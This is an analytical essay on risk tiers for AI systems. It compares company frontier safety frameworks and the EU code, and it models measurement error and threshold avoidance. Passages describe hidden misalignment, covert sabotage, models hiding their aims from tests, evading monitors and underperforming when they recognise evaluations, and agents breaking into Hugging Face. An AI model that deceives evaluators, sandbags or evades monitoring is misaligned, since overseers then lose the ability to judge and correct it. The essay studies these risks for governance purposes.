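According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the same update merged two domains, misalignment and machine-learning research. There is a good argument for considering them together, because a misaligned model could probably do the most lasting damage where it helps build and test its successors, and a model that does such work is much less worrying if it has no hidden aims. An any-one rule that treated the domains separately would miss that combination. Anthropic makes the same connection when it expects its misalignment threshold to matter first inside AI companies.

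Google DeepMind then assesses the model's capabilities overall and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Such an assessment can account for interactions that a formula would miss, but outsiders can't recalculate it. The review of version 3.1 describes the update as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Where autonomy, tools and reach come in

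Although these frameworks are mainly about capability, the other dimensions enter them in different places.

Autonomy sometimes counts as a dangerous capability. Replacing a team of researchers, for example, requires a model to work for long periods without direction. OpenAI also lists "long-range autonomy" and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, but it is still developing ways to describe and test these dangers and has set no High or Critical thresholds for them. In all these cases, the companies are measuring how well a model could work alone, whereas Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels measure how much a user lets it do so.

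Frameworks mostly treat tools as part of the test set-up. A model that answers questions badly from memory may do much better if it can search the web and run code, so a test without tools can put it below a threshold that a customer's version would cross. OpenAI took account of this in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse and use a computer, as High for biology as a precaution. In an edition covering twelve company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only seven committed to looking for a model's best performance.

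Breadth of deployment affects which safeguards a model gets and when, but rarely its level. The main distinction is between release and internal use. OpenAI requires misuse safeguards for external deployment, and Google DeepMind extended its reviews in 2025 to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic's risk reports must cover all its public models, but they must cover an unreleased model only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. That includes at least any model that does fully autonomous research on a large scale.

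None of these thresholds depends on how many people use a model. The mass chatbot's model, with a capability score of 2, could gain another hundred million users without passing any of them. Companies differ on whether to count slow influence on opinion. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and handles it through rules for how its models behave and limits on political use.

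### Meta's enabling capabilities

Meta's February 2025 framework began with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the capabilities they require. For each outcome, it described threat scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network, and listed the "enabling capabilities" an attacker would need. A model reached the Critical level only if it would make a whole scenario possible, so it had to have every capability on the list.

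A model meets the rule if it can complete every step of at least one scenario. This is an AND gate within each scenario and an OR gate across scenarios, as in a fault tree. Suppose the network attack has four steps: finding a weakness, breaking in, moving through the network and avoiding detection. A model that excels at the first three but can't avoid detection can't complete the attack, so averaging its four scores would exaggerate what it can do alone.

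But attackers can supply some of the four capabilities the attack requires themselves. A criminal group with an expert in avoiding detection needs the model's help with only the other three. Meta partly dealt with this through a High level, below Critical, for models that give significant help towards a scenario without making it possible. Meta would restrict such a model to a core research team until safeguards had lowered the risk.

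Meta also required that a model "uniquely" enable the scenario, which made the model's level depend on what other technology existed. If two companies built equally dangerous models, the second might not count as unique. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new weapons by comparing a team that has the model with one that has only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's biology threshold similarly uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Because these baselines are fixed, a model's level doesn't fall when a competitor releases something dangerous.

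### Environment, threat source and capability

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It analyses each danger by the environment in which people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. Yellow lines are early warnings, and red lines mark intolerable risk. These lines divide models into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone for controlled use with stronger safeguards, and a red zone in which development or deployment should stop.

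This comes closer to a complete pathway than capability alone. For example, if a model that can find flaws in industrial control software is kept in a sealed test laboratory, the environment is missing. If it is used in a factory where only trusted engineers can reach it, there may be no threat source, provided the model itself has no harmful aims. If it is on the open internet, all three elements are likely to be present.

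The developer can test for the capability before release, but it often has to guess the other two elements, who will use the model and where. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run), it has to assume the worst about both, and the three-part analysis gives nearly the same answer as a capability threshold. The extra elements are most useful when the developer keeps control of access, because it can then use them to identify safeguards other than making the model less able, such as checking who the customers are.

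In the laboratory's first tests, in July 2025, no model was in the red zone, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Those models are now far behind the frontier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Tiers in the EU code of practice

Developers with models in the top tier under Article 51 can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

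The developer must define its own "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and may also include propensities, risk estimates and other suitable measures. A propensity is what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users, rather than what it can do.

The code separately lists affordances, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do, alongside other sources of risk. Together, these include access to tools, the degree of human oversight, the release strategy and the number of users. Developers must consider them when analysing a risk, but need not build them into the tiers. Two of the dimensions, tool access and breadth, therefore matter mainly when the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.

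| What the developer considers | Example | Role in the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Can find and exploit software flaws | Required |
| Propensities | Tends to hide mistakes from users | Optional |
| Affordances | Can send email and run code | No specific role, but part of the risk analysis |

The code requires a developer to define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. A common weakness of fixed levels is that once every leading model has reached the highest one, the scale can't show that the next model is riskier. The Future of Life Institute's count of strong properties had this problem, and OpenAI's two-level scale could develop it for cyber-attacks if leading models reach Critical, the highest level. Under the code, a developer in that position would have to add a higher tier.

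Under the code, each developer chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could put equally capable models in different tiers. The code also requires tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI's framework leaves out. A company may therefore need one set of levels for the law and another for its own policy. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents.

### An argument that depends on one low factor

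A company's argument that its models are safe enough matters as much as where it sets the threshold. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic bases its misalignment case on a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent most kinds of resulting catastrophe. If a model did have such hidden misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would work.

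Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

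The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

The conclusion is logically sound. Sabotage requires a model that can carry it out covertly, has a reason to do so and gets past the safeguards, so the risk is low if any one of these conditions is very unlikely. Anthropic expects this kind of argument in its policy, which allows an early safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is only just plausible.

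The trouble comes when that condition changes. Suppose two assessors agree that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of covert sabotage. One of them trusts the company's alignment training and monitoring, and the other doesn't. The numbers are invented:

| | Capable | Harmful aim, if capable | Safeguards fail, given both | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting assessor, current model | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0.02% |
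| Doubtful assessor, current model | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Trusting assessor, next model | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Doubtful assessor, next model | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |

If low risk means under 1%, both assessors rate the current model low-risk, even though they disagree tenfold about the other factors. The disagreement affects the rating only when capability rises. One assessor then rates the next model low-risk, while the other puts its risk at five times the limit.

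Even this calculation is probably too favourable, because it leaves the other two columns unchanged as capability rises. A model that is better at acting covertly is also better at hiding its aims during tests and at avoiding monitors, so one improvement could weaken all three barriers at once. Anthropic acknowledges some of this in the limitations of its argument: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks, and capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

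Two of the four conditions in Anthropic's misalignment threshold, reliance and access, are already growing. Mowshowitz, citing Calvin's list, reports that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at the company. If the case for low risk depends mainly on the models' lack of ability, Anthropic will need a new case at about the time it relies on the models most.

METR's other reviews suggest how soon this could happen. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

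### Should capability decide the level?

The best argument for capability-led triggers is that a developer can test a model's capabilities before outsiders use it, as OpenAI did with Astra, while the number of users and the permissions they grant are unknown until later. Capability is also the hardest dimension to reverse. Nobody can recall a dangerous model after someone has copied its weights, whereas an operator can quickly withdraw an agent's access to a bank account.

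A capability test can also set an upper limit on what a model can do. If a model can't help make a biological weapon even with good tools, unlimited attempts and its safeguards switched off, no ordinary customer's settings will change that, so one test by the developer can cover thousands of deployments. The limit is only as reliable as the test, though, and a model may become more capable when someone finds a better way to use it.

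The argument against this approach is that many harms, such as an accident caused by the plant agent, can occur with capabilities far below these thresholds. They depend on permissions that the model's developer may not know about.

Scale can matter just as much. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 10 million actions. If it takes 1,000 actions a day, it will average one such mistake every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If thousands of copies together take 10 million actions a day, they will average one every day, even though the capability test gives the same result in both cases.

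Supporters can reply, with some justification, that the frameworks are about catastrophes and that other laws should deal with valves and billing errors. But a trigger tied to release would have come too late for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A test of one model's hacking ability also doesn't measure the number of agents, what they could reach or how closely anyone was watching, all of which mattered in that case.

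Capability thresholds make most sense as a minimum level that the developer sets before release. Low scores on other dimensions shouldn't be able to reduce that level, but permissions and scale should be able to raise it. Anthropic's misalignment threshold already works partly this way, but its other three thresholds depend on what models can do, regardless of how many copies are running or what permissions they have.

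## Measurement error, avoidance and systems that change after release

The examples so far assume that every score is correct. But tests are sometimes wrong, companies have reasons to want low scores, and a system can change soon after it is assessed. The combination rule partly determines how much these problems affect the tier.

### Four uncertain scores

Suppose an assessor scores a system on four dimensions, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. About two-thirds of the scores will then be within a point of the true value. Averaging the four scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to half a point, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Adding the scores instead is equally precise relative to the scale, since both the error and the scale are four times as large as the average's.

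The highest score tends to overstate the danger. If all four dimensions are really at the same level, the highest score is the one with the largest upward error, and on average it is about one point too high, while the lowest is about one point too low. The upward bias nearly disappears for a system like the lab model (4,1,1,1), because a low score would need a very large error to exceed the high one.

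The table shows how often a system is misclassified when all four true scores are one point below the threshold, so it should stay out of the tier, and when all four are one point above the threshold.

| Rule | Wrongly included | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 50% | 0.06% |
| Counting, two passes | 12% | 1.4% |
| Average | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Counting, three passes | 1.4% | 12% |
| All-required | 0.06% | 50% |

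The two mistakes rarely cost the same. If oversight costs €1 million a year and an accident costs €500 million, as assumed earlier, missing a system with a 1% annual chance of causing an accident saves €1 million a year but loses an expected €5 million. This favours the any-one rule for severe harms, even though the rule also brings in many safe systems.

The average looks like the best compromise in the table only because all four true scores are on the same side of the threshold. The plant agent's true scores are (2,3,1,4), which average 2.5. More careful measurement would make that average more precise, but the average would still be a poor guide to what the agent could do in a chemical plant.

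When factors are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If each of four factors is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 2^√4 = 4. For the invoice agent, whose estimated loss is €1,000 a year, there would be about a two-thirds chance that the true figure was between €250 and €4,000, and a 5% chance that it was above €10,000, where the company's top tier starts. If the estimate were €5,000, the chance of being above that boundary would be 31%.

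Uncertainty of this kind also raises the expected loss. If the central estimate is €1,000, an error of a factor of four adds €3,000 when the estimate is too low but subtracts only €750 when it is too high. If the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the expected loss is about €2,600. A company that sorts agents by expected harm may therefore need to put a poorly understood agent in a higher tier than a familiar one with the same central estimate.

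Errors in different dimensions are often correlated. A model that recognises a test and holds back could get scores that are too low for both capability and autonomy. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, averaging the four scores cuts the error by only a fifth instead of a half, and the upward bias of the maximum falls to about 0.7 points. If all four scores were always off in the same direction by a factor of two, their product would be uncertain by a factor of 16.

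### Safety buffers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends a safety buffer at each tier boundary so that borderline systems aren't placed too low. Each buffer's size should match the likely measurement error, and buffers should be larger in higher tiers.

Even a good general measure of capability has noticeable error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If a tier started at 155, the model would fall below it on the central estimate, but a buffer based on the upper end of the interval would include it. The interval is almost 7 points wide, about a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

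If a regulator added a buffer by lowering all four thresholds by one point, the share of wrongly missed systems would fall from 50% to 9% under the all-required rule, but the share of wrongly included systems would rise from 50% to 94% under the any-one rule. A regulator with an any-one rule should probably reserve buffers for the dimensions where a miss would be most serious.

### How companies lower their scores

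One purpose of tiers is to give companies a reason to make their systems safer. This becomes avoidance when the score falls much more than the harm does. The public agent (4,4,4,4) could leave the top tier in a different way under each rule:

| Rule | The tier starts at | Way out | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sum of 12 | Cut five points wherever it is cheapest | (1,4,2,4) |
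| Multiplicative | Product of 81 | Reduce one factor to its minimum | (4,1,4,4) |
| Any-one | One score of 4 | Bring every score just below the threshold | (3,3,3,3) |
| Counting | Three scores of 3 or more | Bring two scores below the threshold | (2,4,2,4) |
| All-required | Four scores of 3 or more | Bring one score below the threshold | (4,4,2,4) |

Under the additive rule, the company could lower its score by switching to a cheaper, weaker model and serving fewer customers. The agent would still control powerful tools without supervision, and it might make more mistakes. Under the multiplicative rule, the company could cut the score from 256 to 64 by appointing someone to approve every action. The lower score is justified if that person checks each action properly, but the risk hardly changes if they click "yes" all day.

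The any-one rule is the hardest to escape for a system that scores high on everything, because the company has to lower its score on all four dimensions. But it encourages companies to keep their systems just below every threshold, like the office assistant (3,3,3,3). The all-required rule is the easiest to escape, since lowering one score is enough and the company can choose the cheapest change. With a lookup table, a company will look for the nearest cell in a lower tier, so a regulator can check beforehand what a company would have to do to cross each boundary.

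### Banks at year-end and firms with 49 employees

The Basel Committee scores the largest banks with a weighted sum, and the banks have had years to learn how to lower it. The score has relied mostly on figures from the end of the financial year, so a bank can gain by shrinking for a few weeks. Suppose a bank would score 240 points on most days but cuts its score to 225 by 31 December. It stays below the boundary at 230, and its extra capital requirement is half a percentage point lower.

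*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a 2019 European Central Bank working paper by Markus Behn and three colleagues, looked for this behaviour and found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. The effect was stronger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at those that could adjust their balance sheets more easily.

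In a 2020 Federal Reserve paper, Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende found that the largest US banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter mainly by reducing one indicator, the face value of their derivatives contracts. Adding indicators into a single score encourages this, because a bank can lower the total by reducing whichever indicator is easiest to change. It can often cancel contracts that offset each other without giving up much business, whereas closing branches or turning away depositors would be expensive.

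In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures. For AI systems, an average would suit deployment breadth, because harm from wide use builds up over time. For tool access, an assessor should instead use the widest permissions the agent had during the period, because an agent that can transfer money on only one day of the year can still empty an account that day.

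Thresholds for company size produce a different pattern, in which firms gather just below the line. Many French labour laws apply from 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that the number of French firms dropped sharply at that size in data from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

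Some of these firms may have been larger than they claimed. In 2022 Philippe Askenazy and colleagues compared French firms' self-reported headcounts with social-security records of individual workers. The cluster below 50 employees was much less visible in the records. AI regulators should therefore prefer indicators that someone other than the company can check, such as a cloud provider's computing records or a bank's list of software allowed to make payments.

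These studies concern banks and employers, and AI tiers are too new for comparable evidence, but AI developers have some of the same opportunities to avoid thresholds. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by 5% and stay below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, probably with little loss of capability.

### The dispute over perplexity

Some developers now propose to limit how capable their models become until safeguards catch up, which makes the choice of indicator more important. *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, 30 November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards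 (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations at each step. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. A model gets this score after pretraining, in which it learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

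*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives perplexity scores of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These must be logarithms, because perplexity itself can't be below 1. Under the proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, developers would promise not to cross common limits until they understood their models and could monitor them well enough. He didn't propose a value or a date for the first limit.

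Models could reach a limit much sooner than past trends suggest. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company measured on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

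Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. The comparison in the table uses Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

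| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 is better | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cautions that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, and that the index results come from different test configurations. These differences matter less for comparisons within one company, which Kaplan's argument mostly relies on.

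Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that the loss gets worse but the model is no weaker. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

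Companies' scores are hard to compare even without cheating. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that scores depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 125 pieces and the other into 100, the losses per piece are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but differences in the data would remain.

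Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful, partly for following one company's models over time. But OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so they missed most of that period's progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the curve's recent acceleration comes from the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation. Radar Digital reports that other indicators of capability have accelerated less, and that researchers don't yet agree on why.

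Kaplan's objections are strong against loss as the only measure, but Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so how much the objections matter depends on how the limits are combined. Suppose developers set one limit on loss and another at 145 on the capability index, and GPT-4.5 crosses only the first while o3 crosses only the second. If crossing either limit is enough to stop a model, the rule stops both models. If a model has to cross both limits, the rule stops neither, and a developer can evade it by making a model's loss look worse. Under the either-limit rule, doing that doesn't help if the model's capability score is too high.

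Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but they are difficult to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

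The exchange also revealed that California's training-compute threshold no longer identifies which models are at the frontier. The state's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that were the most capable available. Those models fall outside the definition, though the law may still cover Anthropic as a company because of other models it has trained.

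### When a customer grants write access

A developer largely settles a model's capability before release. The company that builds a product on the model then decides how often the product asks for approval and which tools it offers. Customers choose the permissions, and breadth depends on how many people adopt the product. No single party knows all four scores at the start, and several of them can change later.

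For example, an accounting-software company builds an assistant on another company's model. The assistant works through a customer's books overnight without asking for approval. Each customer has its own installation with a few users, and the assistant can only read the accounts, so its scores are (3,3,1,2). One customer, a building firm, then ticks a box that lets the assistant edit the books and change suppliers' bank details. The assistant's score for tools rises to 3.

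| | Read access (3,3,1,2) | Write access (3,3,1,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 10 |
| Product | 18 | 27 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Dimensions at 3 or more | 2 | 3 |
| Open pathway | None | Agent harm |

A mistake could now send a supplier's payments to the wrong account for weeks. The assistant moves up a tier under the pathway rule, which requires at least 3 for both autonomy and tools. The maximum and the minimum don't change. The model is the same as it was the day before, and its developer probably doesn't know that anything has happened.

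### Who should classify the system again?

The accounting-software company is in the best position to take on this duty, because it chose the model, designed the approval process and controls the box that the customer ticked. The building firm made the change, but it may not know the assistant's capability score or the combination rule. The model's developer knows the capability score but can't see the permissions.

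That company could classify every configuration before selling the product, since three approval settings and four levels of permission give only twelve combinations. When a customer selects a combination in a higher tier, the software could require the extra safeguards before granting access. The customer would remain responsible for facts the software can't detect, such as whether the person approving payments actually reads them.

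Existing laws cover only part of this. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on the original provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The building firm has done neither, since the assistant still does bookkeeping, which isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Canada's directive on automated decisions is broader, because it requires federal departments to update their assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes.

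Some agents can find and connect to new tools while they run, so their tools may change without any action by a person. An assessor should score such an agent on everything its permissions allow it to connect to. If that makes the score too high, the operator can restrict the agent to an approved list of tools.

### Classifying at fixed points

Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers classify a model repeatedly, starting before training:

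| Point | Basis for the tier | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Forecast from compute, data and architecture | Protects the model from theft and plans later safeguards |
| During pretraining | Tests at several checkpoints | Adds precautions if the model exceeds the forecast |
| After pretraining | Tests of the base model, plus plans for further training | Prepares safeguards for the finished model |
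| After further training | New tests with the safeguards in place | Decides whether to consider release |
| After release | New threats or increases in capability | Adds safeguards if the model enters a higher tier |

Starting early matters because a thief can copy a model before its final tests. The memo acknowledges that the forecasts are less reliable for reasoning models and for models that specialise in fields such as biology. A forecast based on compute would also have underestimated the Claude models that reached the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

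After release, a model's tier can rise even if the model stays the same. Someone may discover a new jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), or a skilled criminal group may start using AI. Better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools, can also make an old model more capable. Testing every old model after each of these changes would be expensive. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group, although nobody yet knows how reliably one model's results apply to the others.

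Their two reasons for reclassifying a released model are changes in the threats and increases in capability. Neither clearly covers the building firm's assistant, whose permissions changed while the threats and the model's capability stayed the same. Classifying at fixed points suits the developer's part of the score, but autonomy and tool access need a new classification whenever someone changes the settings. Developers can't add a new safeguard to every copy of a model whose weights are public, so the assessment before such a release has to allow for future jailbreaks and scaffolding.

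The memo favours having a mix of companies, governments and outside auditors run the process, but does not settle how large a role each should have. Companies have the expertise, but competition tempts them to cut corners. Governments are better placed to estimate what malicious groups can do, and the memo argues that the public should decide how much risk is acceptable. The experts at the meeting it summarises agreed that the current mix is probably not the best.

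### Slower to leave than to enter

If a system can leave a tier as soon as one measurement falls below the threshold, random errors will move it in and out. Suppose a service is exactly at the user threshold, and each quarterly count is equally likely to come out too high or too low. Its count would fall below the threshold in half of all quarters. If the rule required four consecutive quarters below the threshold, as the Federal Reserve generally does for banks, any given four would qualify about 6% of the time. Requiring several low measurements in a row also makes it pointless to reduce a score for just one reporting date.

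But a slow exit from the higher tier weakens the incentive to make a system safer. If the building firm withdraws the assistant's write access, the assistant can no longer change anyone's bank details, so keeping it in the higher tier for a year would serve little purpose. A firm that expects a year of extra duties either way has less reason to remove the permission early.

How long a system must wait before moving to a lower tier should depend on how quickly the danger disappears and how easily someone can verify this. A system that loses a permission could move down soon afterwards, provided that its logs show the change and the firm has to classify it again before restoring access. User numbers fluctuate, so a year is a reasonable wait when the tier depends on how widely a system is used. A lower score on a capability test is weak evidence that a model has become safer, because the test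 may have missed something or the model may have performed below its ability. The developer should have to explain what changed in the model before it moves to a lower tier.

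## One tier or separate tiers for separate dangers

When the building firm gave its bookkeeping assistant write access, only one danger grew. But if each tier carries a fixed set of duties, moving up a tier changes all of them. A regulator could instead tie each duty to the danger it addresses, without combining the dangers into a single tier.

### The case for one tier

The argument for a single tier rests on four premises:

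1. Oversight duties come in bundles.
2. Companies need to know in advance what the law will require.
3. Regulators have few staff and can't treat every system as a separate case.
4. The public needs a simple label.

Some regulatory requirements belong in one bundle, but not all. Incident reports, good records and a named person in charge help against every danger, so it makes sense to require them together. Some decisions also can't be split. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and that approval has to be a yes-or-no decision. But two approved models may still need different safeguards afterwards.

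Suppose the shared duties cost €300,000 a year and each of four special safeguards costs €200,000. Compliance for a system with one serious danger would cost its owner €1.1 million a year if the tier requires all four safeguards, and €500,000 if it requires only the relevant one. For a system with all four dangers, the cost would be €1.1 million either way.

Developers' certainty about their duties depends more on clear thresholds than on the number of tiers. The EU has a single top tier for models, but a developer can't predict how the Commission will weigh the seven criteria in Annex XIII. If four dangers each had a published threshold, there would be 16 possible sets of duties, but a company would need to work out only its own. A mistaken score would change one duty instead of all of them. A single tier helps buyers, since a hospital can write "nothing above Tier 2" into a contract.

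A small regulator needs a ranking to decide whom to inspect first, but it can rank systems without using the rank to set the duties that apply to them. A single tier reduces paperwork because each tier has one checklist, but the regulator still needs nearly as much expertise, because somebody has to understand weapons, network permissions and bias to score a system.

The best evidence for a simple label comes from food labelling. Nutri-Score, which France uses, gives each product one letter, while Britain's traffic-light label has separate colours for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt. In 2018 Manon Egnell and colleagues asked about 12,000 people in 12 countries to rank products by nutritional quality. The single letter improved their answers most, and the traffic lights came second. But a shopper with high blood pressure still needs the separate colour for salt, because the single letter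 doesn't show how much salt a product contains.

These premises make a fair case for using a single summary to compare systems, but a much weaker case for giving every system in a tier the same safeguards.

### Safeguards answer particular dangers

Most safeguards block one route to harm and do little about the others. Company policies already reflect this to some extent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the protection of model weights separately from deployment measures.

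| Dimension | Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Protecting the model's weights | Theft of a dangerous model |
| Autonomy | Human approval | Harmful actions that nobody checks |
| Tool access | Permission limits | Mistakes with wide effects |
| Breadth | Bias monitoring | A slight slant that reaches millions |

Suppose the top tier requires all four safeguards and the tier below requires none. Under an any-one rule with a threshold of 4, the lab model (4,1,1,1) and the mass chatbot (2,1,4,1) are both in the top tier. Each gets the safeguard it mainly needs, weight protection for the first and bias monitoring for the second, plus three others. Under an additive rule with a cut-off of 12, both are in the lower tier, and neither gets the safeguard it needs.

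Extra tiers don't solve this if each tier keeps the duties of the one below and adds more. If Tier 2 requires weight protection and Tier 3 adds bias monitoring, the chatbot has to be in Tier 3, so its developer must also guard a fairly weak model against theft. If the order is reversed, the lab model's developer has to monitor for bias unnecessarily. Cumulative tiers can fit every system exactly only if, for any two systems, one needs all the duties that the other needs.

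The excess duties are often easy to meet, though. The lab model has no tools, so its developer can satisfy a rule about permissions by writing "none" on a form. A person is already involved in every step, so an approval rule adds no work. High-grade security for the chatbot's weights is the expensive exception. Over-regulation is therefore a less serious problem with the single tier than the missing safeguards.

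### Reporting a profile

The simplest alternative is to leave the dimensions uncombined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. One is autonomy, and another is efficacy, the power to affect the surroundings. Goal complexity runs from a single aim that the agent pursues directly to goals with many subgoals to balance, and generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle. They apply the grades to a program that plays the board game Go, two language models and a self-driving car:

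| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude's grades add up to 13 and the car's to 14, and the highest grade for each is 4, so a combined score would make them look nearly the same. Their separate grades show the difference that matters for oversight. The car acts directly on the physical world but can only drive, while Claude acts mostly through people and software but can do many kinds of work.

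Even this profile contains a combination rule, because efficacy comes from a lookup table with two inputs:

| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the lower three rows, each step in either direction adds one point, as in a sum. The top row works like an AND gate, since an agent that can only observe has no effect in any environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the table as a rough guide and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

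They argue that without such gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents and create "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". They also point out that a model's profile varies with its tools and setting, so each deployment needs its own profile.

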